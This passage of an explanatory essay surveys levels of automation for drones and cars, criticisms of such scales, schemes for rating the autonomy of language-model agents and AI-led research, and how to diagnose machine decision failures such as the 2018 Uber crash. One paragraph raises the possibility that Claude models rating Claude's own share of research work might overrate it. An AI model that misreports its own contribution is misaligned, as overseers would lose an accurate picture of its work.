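Some researchers combine the four levels into an overall degree of automation, which rises with the level of automation within a stage and when later stages are automated. Both of the changed profiles have a higher degree than the original, since each raises the level of one stage and lowers none. The profile with the veto also ranks above the one with filtered pictures, because selection comes after analysis. But the filtered pictures could still lead to more deaths if the software often mistakes people for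 tarpaulins and the operator is rarely late.

### Who starts it, and who can stop it

Sheridan's group distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, for example when an operator steers a drone while its software holds the altitude. They trade control when one hands the whole task to the other. The operator of the mechanical arm traded control to the computer by pressing a button, and could take it back by pulling on the control stick.

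Taking back control was awkward because the stick and the arm were usually in different positions by then. The designers had to add a separate state in which the system resolved the mismatch before the operator continued. An operator who takes over a drone in the middle of a turn has a similar problem. The ten levels don't cover it, because they describe how a person and a machine divide the work but not the moment when that division changes.

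The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who approves or stops an action, but not who starts it. An operator can launch a drone, or the drone can take off by itself when a river gauge passes a certain mark. A machine that starts by itself does not need much intelligence. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives the examples of airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which have to act before any person could. An airbag either inflates or doesn't, following a rule that its designers tested at length, and nobody would want to approve its decision.

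Machines can also stop themselves. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) lists automatic return to base after a loss of communications among the proven abilities that the US military was not using enough. With this ability, one of the flood drones would return to base if it lost its signal behind a hill. But someone has to choose the rule for a lost signal with the task in mind, because a drone that always returns may leave behind a person it has just found.

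### Carrying out a plan, making one, or choosing the goal

An operator can give a drone a path to fly, an area to search, or an instruction as broad as "help the people in this town". Given a path, the drone decides only how to follow it, for example by choosing rotor speeds. Given an area, it also plans the path. Given the broad instruction, it also has to choose its goals, for example whether to look for more survivors or carry medicine to those it has already found.

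The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow rules with no room for deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action". By this definition, a drone that follows a path drawn by its operator is only automated, although it acts without further human input.

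But a route planner also follows rules. It applies the same procedure every time, yet produces routes that nobody has written down. A more workable test might be whether the designers could have listed all the machine's courses of action beforehand, as they could for an airbag but not for a drone that plans its way around fallen trees.

In the same study, the board sorted abilities by when it expected machines to have them. Machines could already make rule-based decisions on specific tasks in 2016. The board expected them to generate and discard options in the near term, and thought they might define goals in the long term. Language-model agents now routinely draw up their own plans, so the near-term forecast has come true.

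Machines need not take on these functions in order of difficulty. The board's 2012 task force described three military roles. A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors, a team leader plans and replans, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. A person or a computer can perform each function in each role. Most of the autonomy the task force found was in the vehicles, but an armed service could also have software plan a search by assigning areas to six drones that people fly by hand.

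Missy Cummings has proposed looking at the kind of expertise a function needs. According to *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), Cummings builds on an older distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, and adds human expertise and the uncertainty of the situation. A drone needs something like skill to hold its position in wind, and a rule to fly home when its battery is low. It would need knowledge to work out what to do about survivors on a collapsing roof. This helps in deciding what to leave to people, because a service can automate the first two functions completely and still send the third to an operator.

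### Changing after deployment

Two drones that are identical on delivery can behave differently a month later if one keeps its original software and the other adjusts how it labels objects whenever an operator corrects it. The second drone might learn, for example, that blue sheets on the local roofs are usually tarpaulins.

A machine that stores new facts is different from one that changes its rules. A drone that records which streets it has searched will fly differently in the afternoon than in the morning, but it still follows the rule its designers tested. If it changes how it recognises people, the old test results apply only to its earlier version.

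In 2016 the Defense Science Board called for designers to establish that a system is trustworthy before anyone uses it, and for people or other machines to be able to tell during use whether it is still working within its competence. Checks during use matter much more for a drone that keeps learning than for one with fixed software, which can be assured mostly before use. These checks would also have to cover the people who correct the drone, because it learns from their approvals even when they approve proposals in a hurry.

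The ten-level scale does not measure whether a machine learns. A drone that needs human permission for every drop can still change its behaviour a great deal over time, while an airbag deploys without permission and its behaviour never changes.

### What the task is, and whether the machine moves

Paul Scharre, a military analyst at CNAS, treats the task, the human's relation to the machine and the sophistication of the machine's decision as three independent dimensions. He describes a range of sophistication that starts with "automatic" devices, such as mechanical thermostats, which respond to a simple trigger. "Automated" devices weigh several inputs by rules, and "autonomous" ones work out for themselves how to reach a goal.

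These grades are not very firm, because where a machine falls on them depends on how much the observer knows about how it works. For example, a route planner can look autonomous to its user but automated to the engineer who wrote it.

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study also divides systems by whether they have a physical presence. Systems with *autonomy at rest* operate in software, like planning and advisory programs, while those with *autonomy in motion* include robots and vehicles. The board's example is Amazon, which had a recommendation engine (at rest) and a fully autonomous line for packing books (in motion). The distinction can help engineers plan, since a machine that moves needs motors, obstacle detection and testing in bad weather.

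Software at rest isn't necessarily safer, though the names could suggest it is. The board cites payment-card systems that check more than 1,200 transactions a second and identify fraud within 10 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to review each one. Shneiderman mentions stock-market crashes in which trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes. The board also found that the vast majority of the US military's robots and unmanned vehicles were under remote control, so they had little autonomy even though they moved. In the flood, a program that sends boats to the wrong district could do more harm than a drone that flies into a tree.

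### The driving levels

The most familiar levels today are the ones for cars, from the engineering society SAE International.

- At *level 0*, the person does all the driving.
- At *level 1*, a feature controls either the steering or the speed.
- At *level 2*, it controls both, and the driver has to watch the road.
- At *level 3*, it does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when it asks.
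- At *level 4*, it does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring the car to safety without help.
- At *level 5*, it can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

A level applies to a feature, not to the car as a whole. It is not very informative without the feature's operating conditions, such as types of road, speeds and weather. The same car could have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 2 feature for other main roads, and leave the driver to do everything on a farm track. A level 4 shuttle that circles a university campus in dry weather has a higher level than the motorway feature, even if the motorway feature is useful to far more people.

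The levels also leave out some automation. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition excludes emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in how the car moves. A car at level 0 may therefore brake by itself. They accept that the exclusion could be a useful simplification, but wonder how well designers and regulators can work with it.

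Kaber's more serious worry is that the levels do not address safety. Early automation handles the common, easy hazards, so the driver gets less practice but must still take over at a moment's notice for the difficult ones. If drivers lose the skill to deal with moderately difficult hazards faster than engineers can automate it, the middle levels could be more dangerous than the ones below, and a buyer could not tell this from the numbering.

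### The case against a single scale

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force reviewed the many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy and recommended abandoning the idea of levels. It thought the studies focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle has one level for its whole mission, when in practice a person may have to approve one function while the computer handles another.

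Airlines came to a similar conclusion after trying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had given their pilots strict definitions of levels. But pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer on and off in different combinations, and these could not be ranked from lower to higher. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. Oil-drilling engineers also struggled with levels. At a workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger, whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels, asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody did.

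Bradshaw and colleagues raise seven objections to levels, some stronger than others. One is that levels do not always have an order, because it can be unclear which of two actions is higher. The drones' veto and filtered pictures are an example, since only a convention about stages ranked one above the other. Another objection is that levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as interchangeable. They also object that levels give designers too little guidance, which is true, but true of most classifications too.

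Assigning a separate level to each stage addresses part of this criticism, but it can produce long profiles. If three of a drone's functions (altitude, route and drops) each have four stages, the profile has 12 entries, or 36 if the arrangement differs between launch, search and return. Such a profile would be accurate, but hardly any two systems would share one, so people could learn little about one system from experience with another. Jamieson and Skraaning similarly warn that finer schemes could describe unique situations and lose the general predictions that designers want.

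The Defense Science Board instead wanted designers to look at a system by role, by phase of the mission, and by the trade-offs that automation brings. For instance, a plan that a computer has optimised for expected conditions may be brittle in unexpected ones, and an efficient planner may get locked into a wrong plan. These trade-offs are worth discussing, but the framework doesn't settle them, and it gives a buyer no quick way to compare two drones.

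Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to computer automation forces designers to give up one to get the other, and instead puts them on separate axes. Playing the piano has high human control and low automation, an airbag has the reverse, and a mousetrap has little of either. For most difficult tasks, designers should aim for a lot of both, as with a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. Designers can also go too far with either. Those of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic MCAS system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it.

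The two axes are an improvement for whole tasks, but the trade-off returns for a single decision. Shneiderman approves of a safeguard that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. The safeguard rightly adds automation by taking a choice away from the pilot. The surgeon and the robot can both have a lot to do because the surgeon decides where to cut and the robot steadies the blade. A profile by stages would record nearly the same division of work. Shneiderman also gives no measure of human control, so two designers could put the same drone in different corners of the chart.

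Matthew Johnson and colleagues would start from how the person and the machine depend on each other. According to Kaber, their method, co-active design, analyses this interdependence to determine what designers should automate. In poor light, for example, an operator may be better at recognising a person, but only the drone can fly round for another angle. A good design would let the operator ask for that angle, and a "medium" level of analysis does not convey this. The method needs detailed information about what each party can do, which a designer may not have early on. The critics also disagree with each other. Johnson's work treats people and machines as partners in joint activity, while Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates.

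### The defence

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an exchange that began with an article by Kaber. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but wanted to keep and improve the levels. Kaber proposed that each level come with a description of how people respond to it, including their performance, workload and situation awareness, in both normal and abnormal conditions.

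Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had been collecting such data for 65 years and still could not predict much about complex work. They quoted a warning from 1985 that the necessary data did not exist and probably never would. A review that supported the predictions had covered 18 studies, only four of which had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concepts were flawed and that finer levels would therefore not help. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many machine agents or with one that represented them all. They found nothing in the research on levels that helped them answer this.

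*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defends the scheme as a model of a trade-off. A higher degree of automation helps more while the automation works and does more damage when it fails, which Wickens sums up as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". A designer can use this model without believing the levels are exact. Before giving the drones a veto arrangement, the service should find out how its operators would cope if the software started to propose bad drops.

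Jamieson and Skraaning later tested this idea with professional nuclear operators and reported no support for it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the failures in the study were in the plant's equipment, while the automated assistant kept working. The objection seems sound, since the prediction is about what happens when the automation itself fails. But it only removes a piece of evidence against the model, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that whether the model applies to complex work is still an open question.

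Some of this dispute comes from people attacking and defending different uses of levels. The Defense Science Board objected mainly to using levels as a development plan, in which engineers build a level 4 machine and then move on to level 5. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the board says that people often misread Sheridan's levels, which were a tool for describing what was happening in a system. Sheridan seems to have agreed, and wrote in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously others had taken them. Wickens can be right about the trade-off even if levels make a bad development plan. The criticism from Jamieson and Skraaning is more fundamental, because the design method of Parasuraman and colleagues depends on knowing how each level affects people.

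### Where levels help and where they mislead

Most of the other contributors to the exchange gave levels a limited role. According to Kaber, Mica Endsley still found them useful, but as one of several factors, including the interface and the way people interact with the automation. Neelam Naikar argued that levels record who does each task but not who *could* do it, which matters when an operator falls ill or a drone crashes. Cummings thought levels were useful only for classification. By 2019 Kaber was proposing that designers use the original levels at the start of a project, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, and more detailed ones when they settled the design. For later testing and operation, Kaber mostly recommended other methods, such as Johnson's.

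Levels of autonomy are useful for laying out the options early, when a rescue service may not have noticed that there are any between "the operator approves" and "the drone decides". They are also useful for naming a single permission, as long as the level comes with a function and its conditions. "Level 6" alone could mean almost anything, but "level 6 for packet drops, in daylight, away from power lines" is clear enough for an operator to work with.

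Numbered levels of autonomy mislead most when people treat a higher number as progress. A rescue service with drones at level 5 may feel it should reach level 6 next year, even though the change won't make the drones better at recognising survivors and will give the operator less time to catch their mistakes. Better cameras might save more people without changing the level.

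## How is the autonomy of language-model agents classified and measured?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, defining it as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy, and a simple one can have a lot. For example, a software company that uses a language-model agent to fix bugs can choose how often the agent has to ask before it changes something, while keeping the same model and tools.

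### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate all five by giving one agent the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and completes lines of code | Plans and does the research, calling on the agent for help |
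| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, does the other share, and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work, and asks only when it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the log and, in an emergency, switches the agent off |

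The older ten levels of automation mostly describe a single choice, whereas these levels describe a long job with many choices. An important difference between levels 2 and 3 is that the user may lose the ability to edit the agent's work directly. A user who dislikes the agent's summary of an article can rewrite it at level 2, but at level 3 may have to send a message and wait for the agent to try again.

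Under their safety frameworks, some AI companies assess whether an agent can complete a risky task by itself, such as earning its own money. A level 5 agent might succeed where a level 4 agent fails. But Feng and colleagues point out that the two are about equally risky if the level 4 agent failed only because nobody had pressed "approve".

In this scheme, the user is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. A purchasing agent that needs approval for every order is at level 4 even if a second program gives the approval. Together, the two are highly autonomous in the sense that they place orders without human involvement, so interpreting a level on this scale requires knowing who the user is.

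### Agency is a separate matter

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. In practice, an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background, doing many unsupervised calculations, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

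Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five user roles almost unchanged and add five levels of agency.

1. The agent can only reason and write about material that someone gives it.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case file.
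5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as submitting a final filing or making a payment.

The last two levels differ in reversibility, which Safin and Balta treat as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An official's approval may prevent a wrong payment, but once the money is sent, it is just as hard to recover as if the agent had paid it unasked. To make mistakes repairable, designers have to change the action itself, for example by having the agent prepare a payment that stays pending until the next morning.

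Feng and colleagues present autonomy and agency as separate design choices, but Safin and Balta argue that a designer can't set them independently. They reason that people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent, so it should have only as much agency as it can handle reliably. A simple calculation supports them. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). That may be tolerable in one of their examples of a workable high-autonomy design, an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page, but it would be alarming in an agent that files contracts. Safin and Balta's curves for the trade-off are a sketch with no data behind them, so a designer can't use them to determine how much agency is too much.

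### Ability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, ExxonMobil engineers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate agents from the perspective of a company that has to approve them for use. Each agent gets a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it is technically able to do, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for how much authority the company gives it.

- At *A1*, a person calls the agent for each small task.
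- At *A2*, the agent gives advice, and people carry out everything.
- At *A3*, the agent carries out tasks of several steps under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other way to limit the damage.
- At *A4*, people set the goal and the limits beforehand and do not supervise the steps.
- At *A5*, people set only the policies within which the agent runs an operation.

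Reviewers assess capability first, because it limits which permissions are feasible. They then look for a permission level whose risk the company can accept, considering the possible harm, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3, and describe a data-engineering agent whose permissions the company deliberately set below its capability.

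Separating the ratings lets the company withdraw a permission after an accident without arguing that the agent has become less able. But the rule that links the ratings seems too strict. An agent at C1 can have at most A1, where a person starts every task. The calculator agent has about as little capability as an agent can have, yet making someone start each sum would be pointless. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of maximum levels does not allow this.

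### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate an agent's autonomy without running it. They inspect the code that connects the language model to its tools, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact: which actions it can take, and whether its environment limits them. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed order, whether the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

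Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free agent framework. Eight got the highest score for actions, mostly because they could run any code they wrote, and seven never consulted a person after starting. One, GPT-Academic, could take almost any action in an unrestricted environment but always consulted its user. Averaging the scores would have hidden this combination.

The raters agreed more on some attributes than on others. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is how often raters agreed and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.64 overall, but only 0.47 for whether people could see what the system was doing and 0.30 for actions. The low figure for actions is worrying because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it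 can do. Developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen, which makes the actions harder to identify from the code. The low figure may also be partly due to the formula. When eight in ten applications deserve the same score, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

Reading an agent's code can also give a wrong impression of how much human oversight it has. AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "never", "terminate" and "always". Even on "always", an agent may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so a user who is away can miss the chance to object. An agent that consults its user may also be directing several other agents that act without consulting anyone.

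Inspection takes few resources and is safe because the agent doesn't run. Feng and colleagues accept it as a first check but object that it misses how the agent and its user actually interact. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with increasing help from a standby user. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate. An outside body could use such tests to issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool.

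This test depends on ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose a developer builds a weak agent that never asks the user for anything. It is at level 5 by design. But in the assisted evaluation it fails both alone and with approvals, and passes only when the user does half the work, so it comes out at level 2. A buyer who saw that result on a certificate might expect the agent to collaborate, when it would carry on by itself and make mistakes.

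### Harder tasks, longer tasks

Other researchers make ability the whole of the measure. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy as the most complex task that it can complete reliably from start to finish without help. They use software to divide records of agents' work into meaningful steps, such as "edit the layout", and count the steps to get a task's complexity, *k*. If SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the success rate that the user requires, then

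Autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 70% of four-step tasks, and does worse on longer ones. Its autonomy is 3 for a user who requires 80% success and 1 for a user who requires 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user whose task has more steps than this should break it into smaller tasks. In their example, the user asks the agent to write one part of a machine-learning algorithm instead of the whole algorithm.

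They applied the measure to records from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks grew more complex, even though benchmark designers concentrate on that field. In most other fields, few tasks had more than six steps, so there was little evidence about complex work. The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since an agent that can fill in a twenty-step form could still fail at a proof that needs one very clever step. When a language model compared pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of cases.

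METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it, and then has models attempt the same tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human completion time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

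*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that lists METR's results, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. This means that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The figure is easily misread as how long GPT-5 worked unattended, but the model might finish such tasks much faster than a person. At 80% success its horizon was only 25 minutes, so a company that can't tolerate many failures should expect far less from the model than the better-known 50% figure suggests.

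Horizons have grown quickly since then. In June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, according to *Anthropic's Data Shows AI Is Now Building AI 8x Faster*, a post on the marketing blog The Searchless Journal. The post also gives a doubling time of four months, down from seven months previously. At the faster rate, GPT-5's score from August 2025 would have grown to about 13 hours by June 2026, which is roughly consistent with the 16-hour figure. Extrapolating the same trend would give about 31 hours by November 2026.

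Testing has become difficult because few tasks are still hard enough for the models. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did badly on some of them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any evaluation designed by an AI useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on tasks that need judgment.

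Wang and colleagues object to measuring tasks by human completion time because it depends on both the difficulty of the task and the ability of the people who did it. A bug that takes a new employee two days might take the person who wrote the code ten minutes. The objection is fair, but their own measure has a similar weakness, since its steps come from records of how particular agents did the work. Hours are also useful because a manager knows roughly what a two-hour task is like.

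Neither measure shows how independent an agent is in use. A company could make the model with the longest horizon ask permission before every action without changing its horizon. Researchers have to study usage to learn how much autonomy people give their agents. For its January *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised records of its conversations, including how much autonomy the user had given it.

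### How much of AI research does AI lead?

AI companies now use agents to help build the next generation of AI, and outsiders want to know how much of this work has become autonomous. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to track this. (O\*NET is the US government's database of what people do in their jobs.) The scale has six automation levels, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads", agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

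Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Pistillo and colleagues report them, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

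By November Claude was also writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. This is far higher than the 26% share that Claude leads, because an agent can write code for a task that a person has planned in detail. The share of code mostly measures autonomous action, while the share that Claude leads comes closer to measuring autonomous decisions. Pistillo and colleagues consider measures of quantity, such as the share of code, nearly useless by now because they are already close to their maximum.

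The 26% figure deserves some caution because Claude models assessed Claude's own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own part, the second model may well do the same. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would help if they could re-rate a sample of the tasks by hand.

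A single percentage may also fail to show how autonomy is distributed across projects. If AI leads 26% of a company's tasks, it could be leading about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, whole lines of research proceed with people making few of the detailed decisions. Pistillo and colleagues worry about this case and want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

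METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal Anthropic data, is consistent with the claim that nothing is fully autonomous yet. According to a summary by the website Globaia, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

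### One coding agent, three classifications

Suppose a company has an agent that receives a bug report, makes its own plan, edits the code and runs tests. It can run any code it writes, but only inside a container, which stops it from altering the computer it runs on. When it finishes, it asks an engineer to approve the change before it is added to the live product. The engineer can read its log and stop it at any time, but cannot send it instructions while it works. After a few months, the company stops requiring approval because an engineer can undo any change within a minute.

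| Scheme | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 (approver) | Level 5 (observer) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability C4, permission A3 | Capability C4, permission A3 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Actions higher, environment middle, consulting a person middle | Actions higher, environment middle, consulting a person higher |

Under the user-role scheme, the agent moves to the top of the scale because the engineer can now only watch it or switch it off. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, it stays in the middle because A3 allows actions without approval if they are reversible and someone supervises. Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository as an example of a reversible action. One of the code-inspection scores reflects the loss of approval, but none measures how easily an engineer can undo a change.

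The company's safety officer could therefore describe the same agent as having the highest of five levels of autonomy or the third of five, and both would be correct. The second description depends on the changes being reversible. If a faulty change exposes customers' addresses for an hour, an engineer can restore the old code but can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made. A reviewer who thought of this would probably either ask for the stronger justification that A4 requires, instead of accepting the agent as A3, or again require approval for any change that touches customers' data.

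## How can the quality of a machine's decisions be judged?

One of the flood drones mistakes a blue tarpaulin for a person and drops its packet. A family sheltering behind the chimney finds it. The log records a successful delivery, although the drone would have dropped the packet even if nobody had been there. Another drone correctly identifies a survivor, checks the wind and releases its packet, but a sudden gust carries it into the water. The log records a failure, although the drone chose well given what it could have known.

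This kind of luck partly evens out over many drops, so a success rate is still useful. But it applies only to conditions like those of the test, and an engineer can't tell from it what to repair.

### Why testers cannot try every case

Testers can try nearly every case a simple machine might face. An anti-lock brake compares the reading from one well-understood sensor with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues think that such devices pose no new problems. A drone's choice can depend on the camera picture, its stored information about the streets, its mission and the actions open to it. The number of combinations multiplies with each added factor, which engineers call the state-space explosion. If just 40 factors mattered and each had two possible values, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand of them every second would need 35 years to finish.

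Testers can't try every situation a machine might meet, and they can't draw a random sample as pollsters do, because pollsters know which population they are sampling. Nobody knows, for example, how often a drone will meet a dog on a wet roof at dusk, so testers can't include such cases in the right proportion. An enemy who looks for the machine's weak spots makes this problem worse. A small change in the input can also change the machine's response a great deal, so good behaviour in two similar cases doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a case between them.

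Identical machines also risk making the same mistake. If one drone mistakes a grey blanket for slate, the other five probably will too. Six human spotters would be less likely to share a mistake.

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers have to search for the areas where a machine is likely to fail and look inside it to find out why.

### Finding where a decision went wrong

When a machine makes an error, it helps to know what kind of problem it is before examining the software. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of a radar that detects objects by their movement. If it misses a fast vehicle, something is broken and engineers should be able to fix it. If it misses a slow one, they can make the radar more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms on windy days. A parked vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, and users may have to accept this limitation. For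 many autonomous machines, no theory predicts which cases are easy and which are hard.

If the problem looks fixable, testers check the machine's perception, reasoning and selection in that order. Suppose a drone flies past a woman stranded on a roof. Testers would look at its *world model*, the database it uses to make decisions. If the world model contains a tarpaulin and no woman, perception failed. The reasoning failed if the world model contains the woman but the software inferred that the water was falling and she could walk home.

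To make this comparison, testers need the world model in a form that people can read, and a specification of what it should have contained. The first can be difficult to get because a machine may represent a street in a way that no person would, and the second because what counts as an adequate representation depends on the mission.

The drone may have understood everything correctly, including the woman's need for supplies, and flown on to save its battery. In that case, selection failed. Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals even though the machine's understanding of the world is complete and correct.

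A world model can also be inadequate even if everything in it is true. A car might brake badly on ice because it records how well its wheels are gripping but not the temperature. Its information might also be too coarse if it shows that it rained this week but not that it has been raining for half an hour. Testers should distinguish an incomplete world model from an incorrect one early in development, because missing information may require a new sensor.

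When perception is at fault, engineers still have to find out whether the problem lies in the algorithm or its training data. A program that learned about cats from pictures of house cats and tigers may not recognise a cougar, even though its code has no bug. Rare cases are the hardest to diagnose. If engineers have only 50 pictures of people lying under blankets, they will probably reuse them many times to balance thousands of pictures of empty roofs. The program may then learn the peculiarities of those 50 pictures. A test that uses the same 50 won't reveal this, so engineers may have to experiment with several algorithms and several samples.

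Some failures come from a mismatch between the machine's plan and the person's, as when the boat and the drone in the earlier example both went left. A tester who checked the drone's data and the operator's account separately would find nothing wrong with either. The tester can find the fault only by comparing the two plans, which requires a record of what the operator expected.

A human-machine team can also fail because it gives the person an unsuitable job. Sparrow and colleagues cite two crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into stationary fire engines. The cars probably worked as their designers intended. Tesla's radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the software ignored such objects and left them to the driver, who otherwise had little to do.

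### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Three months later, Sparrow and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The software might have mistaken her for something harmless like a plastic bag, misjudged her position, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger and left the driver to respond.

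The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later obtained the car's internal data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her, and kept going at 44 mph |
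| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary and partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
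| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised that she was in the car's path, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

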